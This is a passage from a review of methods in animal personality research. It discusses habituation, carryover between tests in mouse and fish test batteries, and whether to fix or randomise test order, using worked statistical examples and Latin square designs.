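The two sides also disagree about what early tests should predict. Biro argued that laboratory studies assume an animal's behaviour in the laboratory is a good guide to how it behaves in familiar, less stressful and therefore more natural conditions. Edwards and colleagues broadly accept this, but reply that some stress is part of what an exploration test measures. They cite an experiment in which exploration of a new environment in captivity predicted exploration in the wild. If that result is general, a stressful first test can be informative about natural behaviour that also involves something new.

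### One emergence test

Biro (2013) replied to his critics in *On the use of rapid assays in personality research*. An experiment from the same year is more informative because it directly compared a test in a new place with repeated tests in a familiar one. In *On the Validity of a Single (Boldness) Assay in Personality Research*, Beckmann and Biro (2013) gave two species of damselfish one emergence test, timing how long each fish took to leave a container and enter an unfamiliar environment. They then observed the same fish repeatedly in their home tanks, recording their activity and how long they took to come out of shelter after a disturbance.

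Behaviour in the home tanks was highly repeatable, but results from the emergence test did not correlate with the first, second or third home-tank observation, or with averages that allowed for each fish's rate of habituation. The researchers therefore question the use of any single test in research on animal personality.

Emergence scores matched neither the first home-tank observation nor the later ones. If they had matched only the first, habituation in the home tank could have explained the mismatch with the later ones.

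The result still has two possible interpretations. Willingness to enter a strange place may be a real trait that has little to do with coming out of shelter at home. One would expect this from Edwards and colleagues' definitions, since one test concerns exploration and the other boldness. Or a single emergence score may contain too much error to correlate strongly with anything.

Even if two tests measure exactly the same trait, the expected correlation between their scores is only the square root of the product of their repeatabilities. If the home-tank averages had a repeatability of 0.9 and the emergence test had a repeatability of 0.4, the expected correlation would be √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60, which a reasonably large study should detect. If the emergence test had a repeatability of only 0.1, the expected correlation would be 0.30, which is much easier to miss.

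Each fish took the emergence test only once, so the test's repeatability is unknown. The experiment is still good evidence against using one emergence score to predict how a fish will behave at home, which is how researchers often use such tests. It is weaker evidence that the score measures nothing lasting about the fish.

### Mice in an open field for a week

In *Repeatability analysis improves the reliability of behavioral data*, Rudeck, Vogl and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how long mice need to settle. They put 68 male mice from three inbred strains into a round arena on seven consecutive days. They were preparing for a painkiller experiment and wanted to know how much the mice normally moved in a familiar place.

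For distance travelled, repeatability was 0.027 over the first three days. It rose to 0.556 over days 2 to 4 and stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6 in every later three-day period. For the share of time that a mouse was active, repeatability rose from 0.199 to 0.634 over the same periods and then stayed above 0.6. Rudeck and colleagues concluded that the first day's behaviour was unreliable and that three days of habituation would be enough for similar experiments.

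Much of the jump may come from the choice of coefficient, so it may be weaker support for Biro than it looks. The published description of the analysis mentions no term for test day, so the result appears to be an agreement repeatability, which counts a drop shared by all the mice as inconsistency. The average distance travelled fell from about 940 centimetres on the first day to 450 on the second and 400 on the third.

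The daily averages and their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the effect. Over the first three days, the variance between the daily averages was about 89,000, while the variance between mice on the same day averaged about 59,000. With a shared drop that large, the usual formula would give a repeatability of 0.027 if the consistency repeatability were about 0.55. For activity, where the repeatability was 0.199, the same calculation gives a consistency repeatability of about 0.7. The mice may therefore have kept their order from the first day about as well as they did later. Rudeck and colleagues published the data, so a new analysis with a term for day could settle the question.

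Even so, the researchers had good reason to wait before giving the painkiller. The mice would have moved much less on the second day than on the first even without the drug, so giving it then could have led the researchers to mistake habituation for sedation. When testing a drug's effect, a stable average level of activity matters as much as a stable ranking of individuals.

The experiment is less useful for deciding whether a first reaction to novelty is repeatable. Each mouse spent five minutes in the arena, but Rudeck and colleagues analysed only the last three to reduce the influence of any stress at the start. They also gripped each mouse by the neck just before the test, to imitate an injection, and put it on a warm plate for four minutes afterwards. The fall after the first day could therefore reflect growing familiarity with the arena, the grip or the whole routine.

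Average distance still varied during the plateau, rising from about 340 centimetres on the fifth day to about 440 on the sixth, when the researchers weighed the mice. The extra handling may have caused dishabituation, though the average was still about 420 on the seventh day, when there was no weighing. A comparison group of unweighed mice would have made the cause easier to identify.

### Which score to use

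The choice of score matters least when the lines are parallel. If Martin's chipmunks did habituate at the same speed, their first and last tests would put them in the same order apart from chance, and Biro and Edwards would have little reason to argue. When lines fan out, as they did in the great tits, both ends of the series give a similar order but differences of different sizes. When lines cross, a researcher has to decide which end to trust. It is best to decide before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever end gives the clearer result.

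Biro's advice is right for someone who wants to know how an animal usually behaves and uses a short test in place of weeks of observation. A researcher who wants to predict how much a damselfish moves about its own territory is not particularly interested in its first hour in an aquarium. Checking the averages and the consistency repeatability is a better way to decide how long such an animal needs to settle than following a fixed rule of three days or ten tests.

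Edwards and colleagues are right when the question is about something an animal experiences once or rarely, such as a young bird arriving in an unfamiliar wood. A bird that takes five minutes to approach a strange feeder may lose the food to a faster rival, even if it would have been the quicker of the two after a week. A researcher can collect more first reactions by using alternate forms of the test, such as different rooms, although they may not all measure the same trait.

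Sometimes the rate of change is itself what someone needs to measure. The manager of a nature reserve, for example, may want to know which animals will get used to a new path and which will keep fleeing from it. Neither a first score nor a settled score shows this. If the manager counted any bird that fed within three minutes as tolerant, birds A and B would both look tolerant after four tests, but A would have changed far more. To use that difference in planning, the manager would need enough tests to estimate each bird's slope, and then a second series beside another path to check whether A again settled faster than B.

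## How earlier tests in a battery change later results

Birds A and B took the same test four times, but in a test battery an animal may take each test only once and still carry experience from one test into the next. A mouse that has just been in a water tank is in a different state from one that has spent the morning in its nest, even if the next test is new to both.

Researchers use batteries partly because they need fewer animals. In the Genes to Cognition programme, which studied how mouse genes affect behaviour, researchers put groups of about 40 mice through five test environments between Monday and Friday. They tested more than 2,700 mice in total. Using new mice for each environment would have taken about 13,500. Batteries also let researchers measure several traits in the same individual, which they need to do to find out, for example, whether bold mice are also aggressive.

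A battery can take up much of a mouse's early adulthood. The largest batteries include 8 to 12 tests and usually last 15 to 50 days, according to *How many different behavioral tests can be performed on a single animal*, an article from Conduct Science, a company that sells mazes.

### How one test can affect another

An animal that has just had a fright may still be tense when the next test begins. *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, a 2021 review, reports that male mice injected with salt water behaved more anxiously in an elevated plus maze than uninjected mice. The salt water contained no drug, so the procedure itself probably caused the difference, which looks like sensitisation.

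Handling can make animals calmer or more stressed, depending on how people do it. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers handled mice gently or roughly for two weeks, then gave them a forced swim test, which measures how long a mouse floats in water without trying to escape. The gently handled mice floated less. In another experiment, prior handling made two strains of rats more active in the open field, which the researchers interpreted as reduced anxiety. Animals in a battery get more handling with each test, so by the fifth test they may be much more used to people than they were at the first.

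An animal can remember what it learned in a test after the stress of the test has passed. If a researcher shows a bird a stuffed hawk above its feeder, the bird's heart rate may return to normal within the hour, but the bird may still avoid that feeder a week later. If the hawk appears several times and never attacks, the bird may learn to ignore it and then react less to the next predator model. A longer rest between tests would remove the stress but might not make the bird forget what it learned in either case.

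A fight can also change later results, because winning can make an animal bolder and losing can make it warier, as in the experiment on trout. If a battery begins with a contest between two fish of similar temperament, the winner may look bold and the loser shy in the next test. The researcher would then find a link between aggression and boldness that the contest had created.

Tiredness is a simpler effect of earlier tests, and probably a shorter-lived one. A mouse that has been swimming or balancing may move less in an open field an hour later, and a researcher could mistake this for fear. A night's rest between tests should usually prevent this.

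The rest periods researchers choose between tests roughly indicate how long they expect the effects to last. In *Altered Ultrasonic Vocalization and Impaired Learning and Memory in Angelman Syndrome*, mice rested for one to three days after an open field test, a week after most other tests, and two to three weeks after a test involving electric shocks. Conduct Science recommends at least a day between different tests and cites a suggested interval of three weeks to restore exploration of the plus maze's open arms. These periods also depend on laboratory timetables, so they can't show when an effect has disappeared. To measure that, researchers have to vary the interval or compare tested animals with untested ones.

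### Mice with and without a history of testing

McIlwain, Merriweather and colleagues (2001), in *The use of behavioral test batteries*, made the second comparison, using their laboratory's standard battery for mice. As McIlwain, Merriweather and Paylor (2002) explain in *Effects of test experience in a mouse behavioral test battery*, the tests run from least to most invasive to minimise carryover:

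1. open field
2. light-dark test, in which a mouse can stay in a dark compartment or venture into a lit one
3. rotarod, a turning rod on which the mouse has to keep its balance
4. prepulse inhibition, which measures how far a faint sound reduces a mouse's startle at a loud sound just after it
5. acoustic startle habituation, which measures how the startle response declines over repeated loud sounds
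6. conditioned fear, in which the mouse learns that a place or sound signals an electric shock
7. Morris water maze, a pool in which the mouse has to find a hidden platform
8. hot plate, which measures how soon the mouse reacts to heat

In the first experiment, male mice of the common inbred strain C57BL/6J took all eight tests, a week apart. The researchers compared them with males of the same strain that took only one test each. They matched the two groups by age so that effects of maturation would not be mistaken for effects of earlier testing.

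The battery mice were less active in the open field, more anxious in the light-dark test, better at staying on the rotarod and quicker to react to the hot plate. The two groups did not differ significantly in prepulse inhibition or conditioned fear.

Practice on the rotarod can't explain the better balance, because each mouse was using it for the first time. In the usual order, the mice had taken only the open field and light-dark tests beforehand. They may have been less nervous about being handled by then, and so quicker to settle on the rod. The light-dark result is more worrying for anyone who relies on mild tests not to affect later results. In the usual order, only the open field test came before it, with a week's rest in between, yet the battery mice still scored as more anxious.

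Earlier tests less easily explain the reduced activity in the open field, since that test normally comes first. A later version of the battery also included a neurological exam. If these mice had a similar exam before the open field, the handling could have affected them. Otherwise the difference may have come from chance or from some other difference in how the researchers treated the two groups.

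In the second experiment, McIlwain and colleagues gave ten-week-old males a shorter battery in different orders. Some were C57BL/6J mice and others belonged to another inbred strain, 129S6. Startle responses changed with test order, but only in the C57BL/6J mice. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* reports results from both experiments for four other tests:

| Test | Battery mice compared with untested mice | Effect of changing the order |
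|---|---|---|
| Open field | Less active | No effect found |
| Light-dark | More anxious | Scores changed |
| Prepulse inhibition | No significant difference | Scores changed in C57BL/6J mice only |
| Conditioned fear | No significant difference | No effect found |

McIlwain and colleagues concluded that some tests are sensitive to earlier testing and others are "immune", but the results for prepulse inhibition suggest that "immune" is too strong. C57BL/6J mice scored about the same whether or not they had been through the usual earlier tests, but their scores changed when the test order changed. A test may therefore be unaffected by one difference in earlier testing but affected by another. Only conditioned fear was unaffected in both comparisons.

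The results also show how a battery could change a comparison between strains. Suppose strain A averages 60 on a startle test and strain B averages 50 when neither has taken any other tests. If earlier tests lower strain A's average by 10 points and leave strain B's unchanged, the difference disappears. A researcher who tested only mice that had been through the battery would conclude that the strains startle equally. Giving both strains the same tests in the same order would not prevent this, because the earlier tests affect the strains differently.

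Võikar, Vasar and Rauvala (2004) put two related strains, C57BL/6JOlaHsd and 129S2/SvHsd, through a longer battery of 12 tests. According to Conduct Science, these mice explored less, had better coordination and were more sensitive to pain than untested mice. These results agree with the first experiment by McIlwain and colleagues, in which battery mice were less active, balanced better and reacted sooner to heat.

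The two sets of results differ on fear and anxiety. Võikar and colleagues found that experienced mice were less fearful of a place where they had received shocks, although conditioned fear had seemed unaffected by previous tests in the earlier work. They also found reduced emotionality, while McIlwain and colleagues' mice became more anxious in the light-dark test. Differences in strain and number of tests may explain the disagreement. It is also possible that repeated handling makes a mouse calmer while repeated exploration makes it less interested in new places. Such a mouse could show fewer signs of fear but still score as anxious because it stayed in the dark compartment.

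These comparisons concern group averages, not the ranking of individual mice. They give good reason to doubt the later scores in a battery, but they do not show how much earlier tests alter differences in temperament within a group.

### Whether a longer gap helps

If the effects of one test fade within a few days, a slow battery should produce different results from a fast one. Paylor, Spencer and colleagues (2006), in *The use of behavioral test batteries, II*, randomly assigned male mice from three inbred strains and one hybrid strain to a battery with tests either a week apart or one to two days apart. They then repeated the experiment with females from two strains. The battery consisted of a neurological exam, the open field and light-dark tests, the rotarod, prepulse inhibition and startle habituation. The five gaps between tests add up to 35 days on the slower schedule and 5 to 10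 days on the faster one.

The schedules made no major difference to the results in either sex, and the strains differed on every behavioural test. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* notes one exception in C57BL/6J males, which travelled further in the open field on the faster schedule. This could be chance. Six groups of mice (four male and two female) and five behavioural tests allow at least 30 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to reach significance even if the interval had no effect.

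Paylor and colleagues concluded that one to two days is enough between most tests. Their results support this for a laboratory that mainly wants to compare strains quickly. But both groups had taken the same earlier tests, so any carryover lasting more than a week would have been present in both. The lack of a difference between the groups could mean that carryover had gone after two days or that it was still there after seven. The second explanation is a serious possibility because previously tested mice in McIlwain and colleagues' first experiment differed from untested mice even with a week between tests.

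The battery also left out conditioned fear, the water maze and the hot plate, so it provides no evidence for shortening the rest period after those more unpleasant tests. Because inbred strains can differ a great deal from each other, a carryover effect too small to hide the difference between two strains might still change how individuals rank within one of them.

### The order of cage mates

The experiments above concern the order in which one animal takes several tests. Laboratory mice usually live in groups, so researchers also have to decide which mouse in a cage to test first. This order can matter even if each mouse takes only one test, because someone has already opened the cage and removed a companion before the second mouse's turn.

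*Behavior Testing in Rodents* describes an experiment that timed how quickly mice pulled their tails out of hot water. The first mouse taken from a cage tended to respond more slowly than the cage mates tested after it. *Cohort Removal Induces Changes in Body Temperature, Pain Sensitivity, and Anxiety-Like Behavior* used records of untreated male mice from studies of 80 strains and treatments, and linked the order of removal to all three measures in its title. Body temperature doesn't depend on what a mouse has learned about a maze, so the disturbance from removing cage mates is a more likely cause than knowledge of the test. However, some mice may be easier to catch, and they may have differed from their cage mates to begin with.

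In *Social housing conditions, hierarchical status and testing order affect behavioral test outcomes*, Schipper, van Heijningen, Karapetsas and their colleagues (2025) studied social rank together with the order in which cage mates were tested. They gave male C57BL/6J mice, housed alone or in groups, an open field test, an elevated plus maze test and a three-chamber social test. The effect of housing depended on the group-housed mice's rank and on when they were tested relative to their cage mates.

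The order in which cagemates are tested could mislead a researcher about the effect of housing. Suppose that mice living alone spend an average of 40 seconds in the open arms of a plus maze, while in shared cages the first mouse tested averages 50 seconds and the last averages 30. A researcher who tested only the first mouse from each shared cage would conclude that shared housing makes mice less anxious, and one who tested only the last would conclude the opposite. Averaging the first and last mice would give 40 seconds and suggest that housing has no effect.

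The order in which cage mates are tested can also depend on the temperament being measured. If a researcher takes whichever mouse is nearest, the boldest mouse may often go first. Its score then reflects both its temperament and any effect of going first. If this happens before every test, the order effect will look like a lasting difference between individuals. Marking the mice and deciding their order before opening the cage would avoid this, though the later mice could still notice that others had gone.

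### Putting the least stressful test first

When the same animal takes several tests, the usual advice is to run them from least to most stressful. *Effects of TBBPA Exposure on Neurodevelopment and Behavior in Mice* (2025), a study of a flame retardant, broadly followed this order and left two days to a week between tests.

Putting a very stressful test late in the battery is meant to limit how many later results it can distort. Suppose that two mild tests each add 1 point to an animal's wariness score in every later test, and a severe one adds 6. If the mild tests come first, earlier experience adds 0, 1 and 2 points to the three scores in order, a total of 3. If the severe test comes first, earlier experience adds 0, 6 and 7 points, a total of 13.

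But in this example, the severe test gives an undistorted score only when it comes first. The rule puts it last, where its score is off by 2 points. Accepting this error is reasonable if all three tests matter equally. If the study is mainly about the severe test, it may be better to run that test first or give it to separate animals.

The experiments on mice only indirectly support the popular rule of running tests from least to most invasive. McIlwain and colleagues showed that order affects some scores, which is a reason to choose an order carefully. They also showed that mice tested in this order still differed from untested mice on several measures. To test the rule directly, researchers would need to run the same battery in ascending and descending order of stress and compare both groups with untested animals. The results would support the rule if the ascending order produced scores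 closer to those of the untested animals.

Researchers also disagree about which tests are the most stressful. McIlwain and colleagues put conditioned fear before the water maze. *Bi-Parental Care Contributes to Sexually Dimorphic Neural Cell Genesis* describes a battery based on theirs that also ran from least to most stressful, but put the water maze first and conditioned fear last. The flame retardant study ran the forced swim test before the water maze and a test in which mice hang by their tails, because the researchers considered those two less stressful in the short term and had left enough time for recovery.

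The circumstances of a test can matter as much as its place in a battery. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* describes an experiment in which the presence of a man, or of a woman wearing a T-shirt that a man had worn, raised stress hormone levels in mice about as much as 15 minutes of restraint or a three-minute forced swim. An open field test placed first because it is considered mild may therefore be much more stressful when an unfamiliar man is in the room.

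Ordering tests by stress does not deal with learning either. *A Comprehensive Behavioral Test Battery to Assess Learning and Memory* describes five memory tests, two of which used a Y-shaped maze. Both Y-maze tests are fairly gentle, so ranking by stress alone would have placed them close together. The researchers instead moved one to the end, as far as possible from the other, so that experience of the first would interfere less with the second. They also changed the pictures and shapes on the surrounding walls after the first test.

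Every animal normally takes the tests in the same order, so each test comes at a particular age and after a particular amount of handling. By the end of a 50-day battery, an animal is seven weeks older and has become used to people. Researchers can't separate the effects of age and handling from those of earlier tests using the battery's scores alone.

In the study of parental care, the researchers recognised that earlier tests might have influenced their results. Where mice raised by both parents differed significantly from others, they repeated the test with mice from the next generation that had not taken the battery. This is a good check on the differences they found, although a failure to find them again could also mean that the generations differed. It would not reveal a difference that earlier tests had hidden, because they repeated only the tests that had given a significant result.

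## Choosing the order of tests and separating carryover from temperament

When bolder animals also tend to be more aggressive, behavioural ecologists call the correlation a behavioural syndrome. Carryover between tests can make a syndrome appear where none exists, even if it does not change group averages like those in the mouse experiments.

### How carryover creates a correlation

Suppose that boldness towards a model predator (A) and aggression towards a rival (B) are unrelated in a population of fish. Each trait has a variance of 1, and A and B are a fish's distances from the group averages. The predator test leaves bold fish worked up and shy fish subdued, which adds 0.5A to a fish's score on the next test. If every fish meets the predator first, its aggression score is B + 0.5A. These scores have a covariance of 0.5 with boldness and a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the correlation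 is:

0.5 / √(1 × 1.25) = 0.45

The researcher would conclude that bold fish tend to be aggressive, although the two traits are independent.

Suppose that a random half of the fish meet the rival first, and that this does not affect their boldness. The correlation in that half is 0. Across both halves, the covariance is 0.25 and the variance of the aggression scores is 1.125, which gives a correlation of 0.25 / √1.125 = 0.24. Randomising the order roughly halves the false correlation.

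Adding a term for order to the statistical model does not remove the rest. An order term subtracts the difference in average aggression between fish that met the predator first and fish that met it second. That difference is zero here, because the rise in aggression among the worked-up fish cancels the fall among the subdued fish. If the predator test also made every fish 2 points less aggressive, the order term would remove those 2 points but leave the part that depends on boldness. The 2-point shift would add scatter, lowering the false correlation from 0.24 to 0.17 in a model that ignores order, and the order term would bring it back to 0.24.

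To find the problem, the researcher has to compare the correlation between boldness and aggression in the two order groups, which is 0.45 in one and 0 in the other. In a statistical model, this means adding an interaction term that allows the relationship to differ between test orders.

The comparison needs about 71 fish in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between correlations of 0.45 and 0. With 20 in each, the chance is about 29%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the correlations are the same. The comparison also fails if the carryover is equal in both directions. If meeting the rival added 0.5B to a later boldness score, the correlation would be 0.45 in both groups, and the researcher might take the agreement as proof that the link was real.

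Carryover can also hide a real correlation. If A and B truly correlated at 0.5 and the predator test subtracted 0.5A from the next score, the measured correlation would be zero when every animal took the tests in that order.

### The case for randomising

The standard advice for comparing average behaviour under different conditions is to randomise their order. Bell (2012), in *Randomized or fixed order for studies of behavioral syndromes?*, gives the example of an experiment in which researchers measured the activity of salamander larvae with and without the scent of a predatory fish in the water, randomising the order for each larva. If every larva had been exposed to the scent first, lingering caution could have kept them still in clean water too, making the scent appear to have no effect.

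Bell cites two papers that recommend the same rule for studies of syndromes, one by Dochtermann (2010) and the other by Logue, Mishra and colleagues (2009), *A behavioral syndrome linking courtship behavior toward males and females*. Their concern is that a fixed order can strengthen or weaken a correlation unnoticed. Varying the order lets researchers at least test for carryover and try to correct for it.

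Logue and colleagues observed male hissing cockroaches in five situations, including competing with another male and courting a female. According to Bell's summary, the study used 70 cockroaches, with the tests in random order and seven days apart. Logue and colleagues found that males that courted their opponents more also courted females more, and called this link "libido".

Carryover could produce the same correlation between the two scores, even in males with no general tendency to court, if courting in one test made them more likely to court in the next. The week between tests makes this less likely, and Logue and colleagues tested for carryover. The most direct check would be to compare the strength of the correlation between males that met the female first and males that met the rival first.

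Randomising test order achieves much less without this kind of analysis. In *Behavioral trajectories of aging prairie voles (Microtus ochrogaster)*, each vole took 12 tests in a random order, with up to three tests a day about an hour apart. The researchers acknowledged that three tests in a day might be mildly stressful, but reasoned that the random order would spread any effect across all the tests. This protects the averages, since no single test always comes third, but an individual vole's scores can still depend on the order it was given. A vole that took its test of social behaviour at the end of a tiring day may look less sociable than one that took it first thing in the morning. Bell points out that a random order helps with carryover only if the researcher accounts for it in the analysis.

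Even when researchers check for order effects, they often compare only the averages. In *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents*, 21 hamsters took a scent test before a social test and 21 took them in the reverse order. The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the seven social behaviours compared. Hamsters that took the scent test first averaged 397 seconds in close contact with their opponents, compared with 336 seconds for the others (p = 0.20). With groups of this size, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Comparing averages suited their purpose, which was to compare groups of hamsters. But anyone using the same scores to test whether hamsters that scent-mark more are also more aggressive would also need to check whether the correlation between the two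 behaviours differed with test order.

### The case for a fixed order

Bell argues for a fixed order because it gives all the animals the same experience before each test. If meeting a predator makes every fish 2 points less aggressive, a fixed order lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. A random order lowers only some of the scores, which adds variation that the researcher has to remove.

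How well this works depends on the kind of carryover. In the invented example below, the true correlation between A and B is 0.50 and each has a variance of 1. Testing A first changes B scores by an average of 2 points, but testing B first has no effect on A scores. In the random-order columns, half the animals take A first.

| Effect of test A on a later B score | Fixed order, A first | Random order, ignored in the model | Random order, with an order term |
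|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every animal | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Varies between animals (variance 1) for reasons unrelated to A or B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Higher by 0.5 for each extra point of A | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The top row supports Bell, because the fixed order gives the right answer without correction. In the middle row, some animals are more sensitive to the first test than others. This obscures the link in every design, and Bell warns that researchers could therefore miss a real syndrome. The bottom row contains the carryover from the fish example, and the fixed order does worst there. The 0.49 in that row is close to the truth only because two errors happen to cancel out.

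A fixed order is therefore safe if carryover is about the same for every animal, but a researcher who uses only one order can't check this. There is some evidence that carryover differs between animals of the same species. In *Long-term anti-predator learning and memory differ across populations and sexes in an intertidal snail*, researchers exposed some snails to the scent of predatory crabs and later observed them without it. In one population, the exposed snails were still less active and took fewer risks than unexposed ones. Four other populations showed no significant differences of this kind. The difference in carryover between populations was only just significant (p = 0.049), and carryover may vary less among snails from one population. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that carryover is equal.

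Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, assumed equal carryover and cited Bell to support their fixed test order. They had kept 42 zebrafish in clear water and 42 in cloudy water for a month. Each fish then took three tests in a row in a divided tank, with about two minutes to settle between them. The researchers timed how long each fish took to leave a planted chamber, then counted the squares it crossed in an open area and its attacks on a mirror. Among the fish kept in clear water, those that left the first chamber sooner tended to be more active in the second (r = −0.38, interval −0.72 to −0.07).

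In about 46% of the trials, however, the fish had not left the first chamber after five minutes, so the researchers netted it and moved it to the next. All the fish took the same tests in the same order, but only the shy ones were netted at this point, so a fish's experience depended on the trait the researchers had just measured, as in the bottom row of the table. Singh and Bhat included netting in their model and found no clear effect on activity (an estimated change of −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.06). Netting therefore probably explains little of the link. But slow fish also spent longer in the first chamber, and no fish took the activity test first, so there is no group to compare them with.

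Repeating a battery in the same order does not separate carryover from temperament. In *Multi-assay approach shows species-associated personality patterns in two socially distinct gerbil species*, 21 gerbils went through the same sequence twice, three days apart: a handling bag, a startle and novel object test, an elevated platform and a meeting with a stranger. The researchers justified the fixed order as a way to standardise the test environment. But a gerbil that startles easily may still be frightened when it reaches the platform on both days.

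If some gerbils consistently carry over more fright from one test to the next than others do, repeatability (R) rises, just as it can when gerbils differ in their experience of captivity. The extra consistency is real, but it comes from how the gerbils respond to being startled.

Bell adds that carryover is not always an error. A fight can raise an animal's testosterone, which may affect how it treats its young minutes or hours later, and animals in the wild experience such effects too. A researcher interested in these short-term links may prefer a fixed order, and should report the time between tests, for example that behaviour near a predator correlated with feeding two hours later. This is reasonable, provided that nobody treats the correlation as evidence that two lasting traits go together, because it might disappear after a night's rest.

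Bell's advice depends on the research question, so researchers can cite it for opposite designs. *Chiroptera Personality* (Schabacker and Knörnschild, 2026), a guide to testing bats, cites the same paper as the zebrafish study in advising researchers to counterbalance the order (spread different orders evenly across the animals) and include rest periods. *EthoCRED*, the framework for pollution studies, also covers whether researchers randomised the type of trial in repeated testing. This suits pollution studies, which mostly compare the averages of exposed and unexposed animals.

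Bell surveyed 25 studies of behavioural syndromes from two journals and found that 17 used a fixed order of tests, 6 a random order and 2 a haphazard one. Four of the six studies with a random order tested for carryover, and none of the others did. One of those four, Martin and Réale's chipmunk study, was also the only one of the 25 to test for an effect of date.

### Putting the most disruptive test last

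Bell suggests a compromise for researchers who want to avoid carryover but have too few animals to correct for it. They can use a fixed order and put the test with the longest-lasting effects at the end. For example, if an animal's stress hormones stay high after it meets a predator but fall quickly after it meets a rival, the rival test should come first.

In the fish example, the predator test affects aggression but the rival test does not affect boldness, so testing aggression first gives the correct correlation of 0. If the rival test had a small effect, adding 0.2B to the boldness score, this order would give a false correlation of 0.2 / √1.04 = 0.20. That is lower than the 0.45 from running the predator test first and the 0.33 from mixing the two orders.

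The compromise depends on knowing which test has the longer-lasting effect. A researcher who guesses wrong gets the full 0.45 and can't detect the mistake without a second group. Stress hormones help estimate how long fear lasts, but not how long an animal remembers what it has learned. The test with the longest-lasting effect is therefore not always the most stressful one, although ordering tests by stress or by how long their effects last often gives the same sequence.

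The benefit is also smaller in a battery with several tests, because every test except the last can still affect the ones after it.

Temperament researchers usually need to run the battery at least twice, so the disruptive test at the end of the first round comes just before the first test of the second. The gerbils met a stranger at the end of their first sequence and went back into the handling bag three days later. If the meeting had a lasting effect, it would influence their second score in the bag but not their first. The longest rest should therefore come between rounds.

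### Twenty-four orders and forty animals

Bell's main practical objection to randomising test order is that studies rarely have enough animals. Four tests can be ordered in 24 ways. With 40 animals, a typical number in the studies Bell surveyed, only one or two take the tests in each order, so the researcher could detect only very large carryover effects.

The objection is strongest if every order has its own effect. But if carryover lasts only until the next test, the researcher only needs to know which test came immediately before. When four tests are given in random order, about a quarter of the animals take test B immediately after test A, and another quarter take B first. With 40 animals, that is about ten in each group, though chance could easily produce groups of six and fourteen.

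Fewer tests have fewer possible orders, so each order can include more animals. In *Population, sex and body size*, researchers tested 240 wild zebrafish for boldness, activity and tendency to join a shoal. Three tests have six possible orders, so each order would have about 40 fish. But the fish came from four populations, and a researcher checking for carryover within each one would be back to about ten fish per order.

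A balanced Latin square makes the numbers even without using all the orders. For four tests, it needs only four sequences:

| Sequence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each test appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other test once. For example, B follows A in the first sequence, comes first in the second, follows D in the third and follows C in the fourth. A researcher with 40 animals would randomly assign ten to each sequence. An odd number of tests needs twice as many sequences as tests, so five tests need ten. Logue and colleagues had too few cockroaches to use all 120 possible orders of their five tests, but a balanced design would have assigned seven cockroaches to each of ten sequences.

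The design assumes that carryover affects only the next test. Test A comes two places before B and D, but never two places before C, so an effect that reached two tests ahead would distort some results more than others. The usual analysis also assumes that effects are additive, so that A changes the next score by the same amount whether it comes first or third.

Balancing the test sequences does not correct the scores for carryover. In *Latin square Designs*, course notes from McGill University, Cue explains that the basic analysis assumes there is no carryover or that a rest period has removed it. If carryover may remain, the model needs a term for the previous test.

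Even with that term, the model would remove only an average shift, as in the fish example. To check whether the correlation between A and B depends on order, the researcher would compare the two sequences in which A comes before B with the two in which A comes after B. Each group would have 20 animals, giving a 29% chance of detecting the false correlation. Schabacker and Knörnschild recommend at least 40 animals for a personality study, and preferably 60 to 100. With 100 animals, the chance rises to about 64%.

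This weakness partly reflects where the methods come from. Medical researchers use similar designs in crossover trials, in which each patient receives several treatments in turn, mainly to find out which treatment works best on average. Senn and Hildebrand, in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, note that statisticians have paid much attention to carryover but little to how individual patients differ in their response to the same treatment. Such individual differences are the main subject of a temperament study.

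### Period effects

An animal's behaviour can also change between tests because it has grown, aged or entered the breeding season. This is a period effect, and it would occur even without an earlier test. With a fixed test order, as in the mouse batteries, researchers cannot separate this effect from carryover.

Reversing the order for half the fish does not separate the effect of meeting the predator from the effect of being tested a week later. Suppose aggression averages 50 points in fish that take the rival test in the first week, and 44 in fish that meet the predator first and take the rival test in the second week. The 6-point difference could come from the week, the predator or both. A third group can separate these effects if it gets the same handling but no test in the first week, then takes the rival test in the second. If its average is 47, the week accounts for 3 points and the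 predator for the other 3. McIlwain and colleagues' age-matched mice, which took only one test each, served a similar purpose.

A four-test Latin square gives more information because each test appears in several positions and after different tests. If the effects are additive, the model can estimate the effect of position separately from the effect of the previous test. But no test comes before an animal's first one, so this design still can't fully separate the effect of having taken any test at all from the effect of being tested later.

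Researchers who only want to compare treatments can often adjust for differences between test periods without knowing what caused them. The NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments and better treatment of laboratory animals, gives the example of a drug experiment in which two groups swap treatments between two periods. The analysis includes both the animal and the period as sources of variation, which makes the estimate of the drug's effect more precise. But adjusting for the period accounts only for changes that all the animals share. If fast-growing fish become bolder sooner than slow-growing ones, the ranking of the fish will change between periods, and the researcher may wrongly attribute this to carryover.

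### Longer rests and separate animals

Leaving more time between tests is the simplest way to weaken carryover, and the gap varies widely between studies. The zebrafish in the cloudy-water experiment had about two minutes, and in 14 of the 25 studies in Bell's survey, at least some tests were a day or less apart. In *House sparrows' (Passer domesticus) behaviour in a novel environment*, the gap averaged 37 days. The 96 birds explored an unfamiliar place alone, with a familiar bird and with an unfamiliar one. A third of the birds took each version in every round, so no version was tied to one part of the season.

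Researchers can help distinguish carryover from temperament by varying the rest between tests. They could give half the fish a one-hour gap and the other half a two-week gap, keeping the test order the same for all. If boldness and aggression correlate at 0.45 after an hour and at 0 after two weeks, the correlation was probably due to carryover. This method needs about as many animals as comparing test orders, but it also works when carryover is equally strong in both directions, which a comparison of orders would miss.

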